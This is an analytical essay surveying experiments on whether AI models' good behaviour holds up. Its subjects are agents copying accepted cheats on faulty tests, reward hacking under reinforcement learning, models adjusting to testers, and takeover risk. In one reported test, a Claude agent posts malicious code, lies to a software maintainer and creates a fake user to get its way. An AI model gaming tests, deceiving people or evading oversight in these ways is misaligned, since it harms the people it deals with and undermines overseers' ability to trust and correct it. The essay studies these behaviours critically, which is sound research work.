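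Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for other agents. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In a separate experiment, agents that had seen a cheat accepted had a cheating rate of 70 percent on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent for agents that had not. Most of this difference disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

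Something similar has happened without a planted cheat. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that were proving mathematical theorems. One discovered that it could make a theorem trivially true by redefining its symbols. The platform stored every accepted proof in a shared library, where other agents found the fraudulent ones while looking for good techniques. According to the technology site tbreak, about 24 percent of the agents audited proofs, warned the others and filed complaints, but they had no way to stop the cheating.

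The contagion may be weaker outside such experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a case in which agents shared exploits on a message board. The agents probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it may mainly have encouraged those that were cheating anyway.

The jump from 7 to 94 percent is the worrying figure for pessimists. Vaid did not change the models, so a company that tested its model only in isolation would not have learned how it would behave in a team. The pattern resembles the human drive to follow a group's norms that Byrnes described.

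Optimists can point to Claude Opus 5.5, which Vaid also tested. It saw the accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time, even though this led to a rejection it could easily have avoided. At least one developer has therefore trained a model whose honesty held up in this setting, though it may not hold up in every setting. Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied its teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

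I don't think these experiments show much about kindness directly. Nobody gets hurt when an agent passes a faulty test, and an agent that sees the system accept a cheat may reasonably conclude that its employer doesn't mind. A more direct experiment would use a cheat that harms someone. For example, an agent that handles pensions might see the system accept a colleague's shortcut that closes cases quickly but leaves some old people underpaid. If agents copied that shortcut just as readily, their concern for the clients would have to be very weak.

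### Whether more reinforcement learning wears niceness away

Some recent experiments appear to contradict Byrnes's prediction about reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues trained versions of a small Claude model on documents about the constitution, then trained them further with reinforcement learning. The benefits of the documents persisted, and the models' behaviour continued to improve.

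However, all of this reinforcement learning rewarded the models for being harmless, while Byrnes was worried about rewards for getting things done. These experiments therefore cannot show whether good behaviour survives rewards that favour something else. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks encourage cheating. They also warn that companies are rapidly adding new kinds of tasks with rewards for results, so older safety data may carry over less well than it used to.

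Jagadeesh and colleagues come closer to a fair test, because most of the training they used was of the normal kind. Their results suggest that a small amount of training in good conduct can have a large effect even when mixed with normal training. They also scored successive OpenAI models on the same traits and found that they improved substantially from o3 in April 2025 to GPT-5.5 Thinking a year later. That trend would be surprising if reinforcement learning always eroded good behaviour, but less so if developers also put more work into good behaviour during that year, as critics of Byrnes had suggested they could.

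Reinforcement learning can also produce the opposite result. In *Greed Is Learned*, Che and Wu (2026) trained models that could see a running measure of their own payoff, such as a balance or a score. The models learned to pursue the displayed number at the expense of the real task, even in kinds of work they had not been trained on. A pension system trained this way might close as many cases as possible, even if people received the wrong amounts.

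So the amount of reinforcement learning probably matters less than what it rewards, which is close to what Christiano thought in 2023.

By November 2026 he had become much more worried. He had recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, but said he was speaking as a private citizen. At the Hinton Lectures, an annual Toronto series organised by the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). A few days later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent.

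His reason, as Field (2026) summarises it in *'Sock puppets'*, is that human-feedback training rewards a model for getting a high score instead of teaching it to help people, and models are learning to game the grading. According to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI新董事严厉警告* (2026), he had said in September that an AI that pursues something correlated with reward might undermine human control, seek power and hide what it had done. Researchers had long considered this possible in theory, and he thought recent incidents had shown it was more than that.

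One of his examples came from a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. A Claude agent posted malicious code on a public software site to help complete its task. When the software's maintainer stood in its way, the agent lied to him and created a false user to support its request. It treated him only as an obstacle. An agent that gave any weight to what he wanted could still have attempted the task, but it would have had a reason to leave him alone.

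This is one incident in one test, and most models behave decently most of the time. Christiano's warning is also compatible with his earlier argument about traces of kindness. The lectures were about whether AI systems will seek control, and a trace of kindness would not prevent that.

Christiano does not think the problem is hopeless. Patel (2026) writes in the introduction to their conversation, *Paul Christiano*, that Christiano expects better grading to help for the next few generations of models. But he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

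### What good behaviour leaves untested

All of these experiments measure what models write or do. Many of them are better evidence than the good answers to moral questions that Soares discounted in 2022, because they show how a model's behaviour changes under training, temptation and social pressure. They still don't distinguish a model that cares about people from one that has learned to act as if it does. The self-other overlap experiments, which trained a model to represent others as it represents itself, don't distinguish the two either.

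There are signs that a model can be partly separate from the character it is trained to adopt. Models that Anthropic had trained on the constitution gave different answers when researchers asked what Claude believed than when they asked "what do you think". Kutasov and colleagues take this to mean that the model has not fully adopted the character of Claude, and they found the same gap in Claude Opus 4.5. If the two are separate in this way, the model's kindness may belong to the character and not to whatever would make the decisions in an unfamiliar situation.

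Researchers might make progress by looking inside models, as Wang and colleagues did for the toxic persona. They could search for features that represent what another person wants and check whether strengthening or weakening them changes the model's decisions when kindness earns no reward. A positive result would show that other people's wishes affect the model's choices, though it would not prove that the model cares the way people do.

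No experiment has given a model real power over people who could not stop it. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls situations in which an AI could successfully go rogue "dangerous inputs". Developers cannot safely create such a situation as a test. They can stage an imitation, but a capable model may recognise it. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports Christiano's view that models already adjust their behaviour to what they believe a tester is looking for. A system that helps an elderly man with his pension while auditors watch may be kind or merely careful, and the difference would appear only if it controlled both the pension fund and the auditors.

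The experiments were also short. Vaid's agents could use their tools up to 20 times, and his networks ran for five rounds. Claude revised its answers by comparing them with the constitution, but it took the constitution as given. Soares worried about an AI that questions its principles as well as its answers. Turner replied that an AI with strong values would protect them, but this is still a theoretical argument. Researchers could start to test it by letting a model rewrite its own principles and train on the result, over many rounds and without a fixed document to return to. After each round, they could check how much weight the model still gave to people it would never meet.
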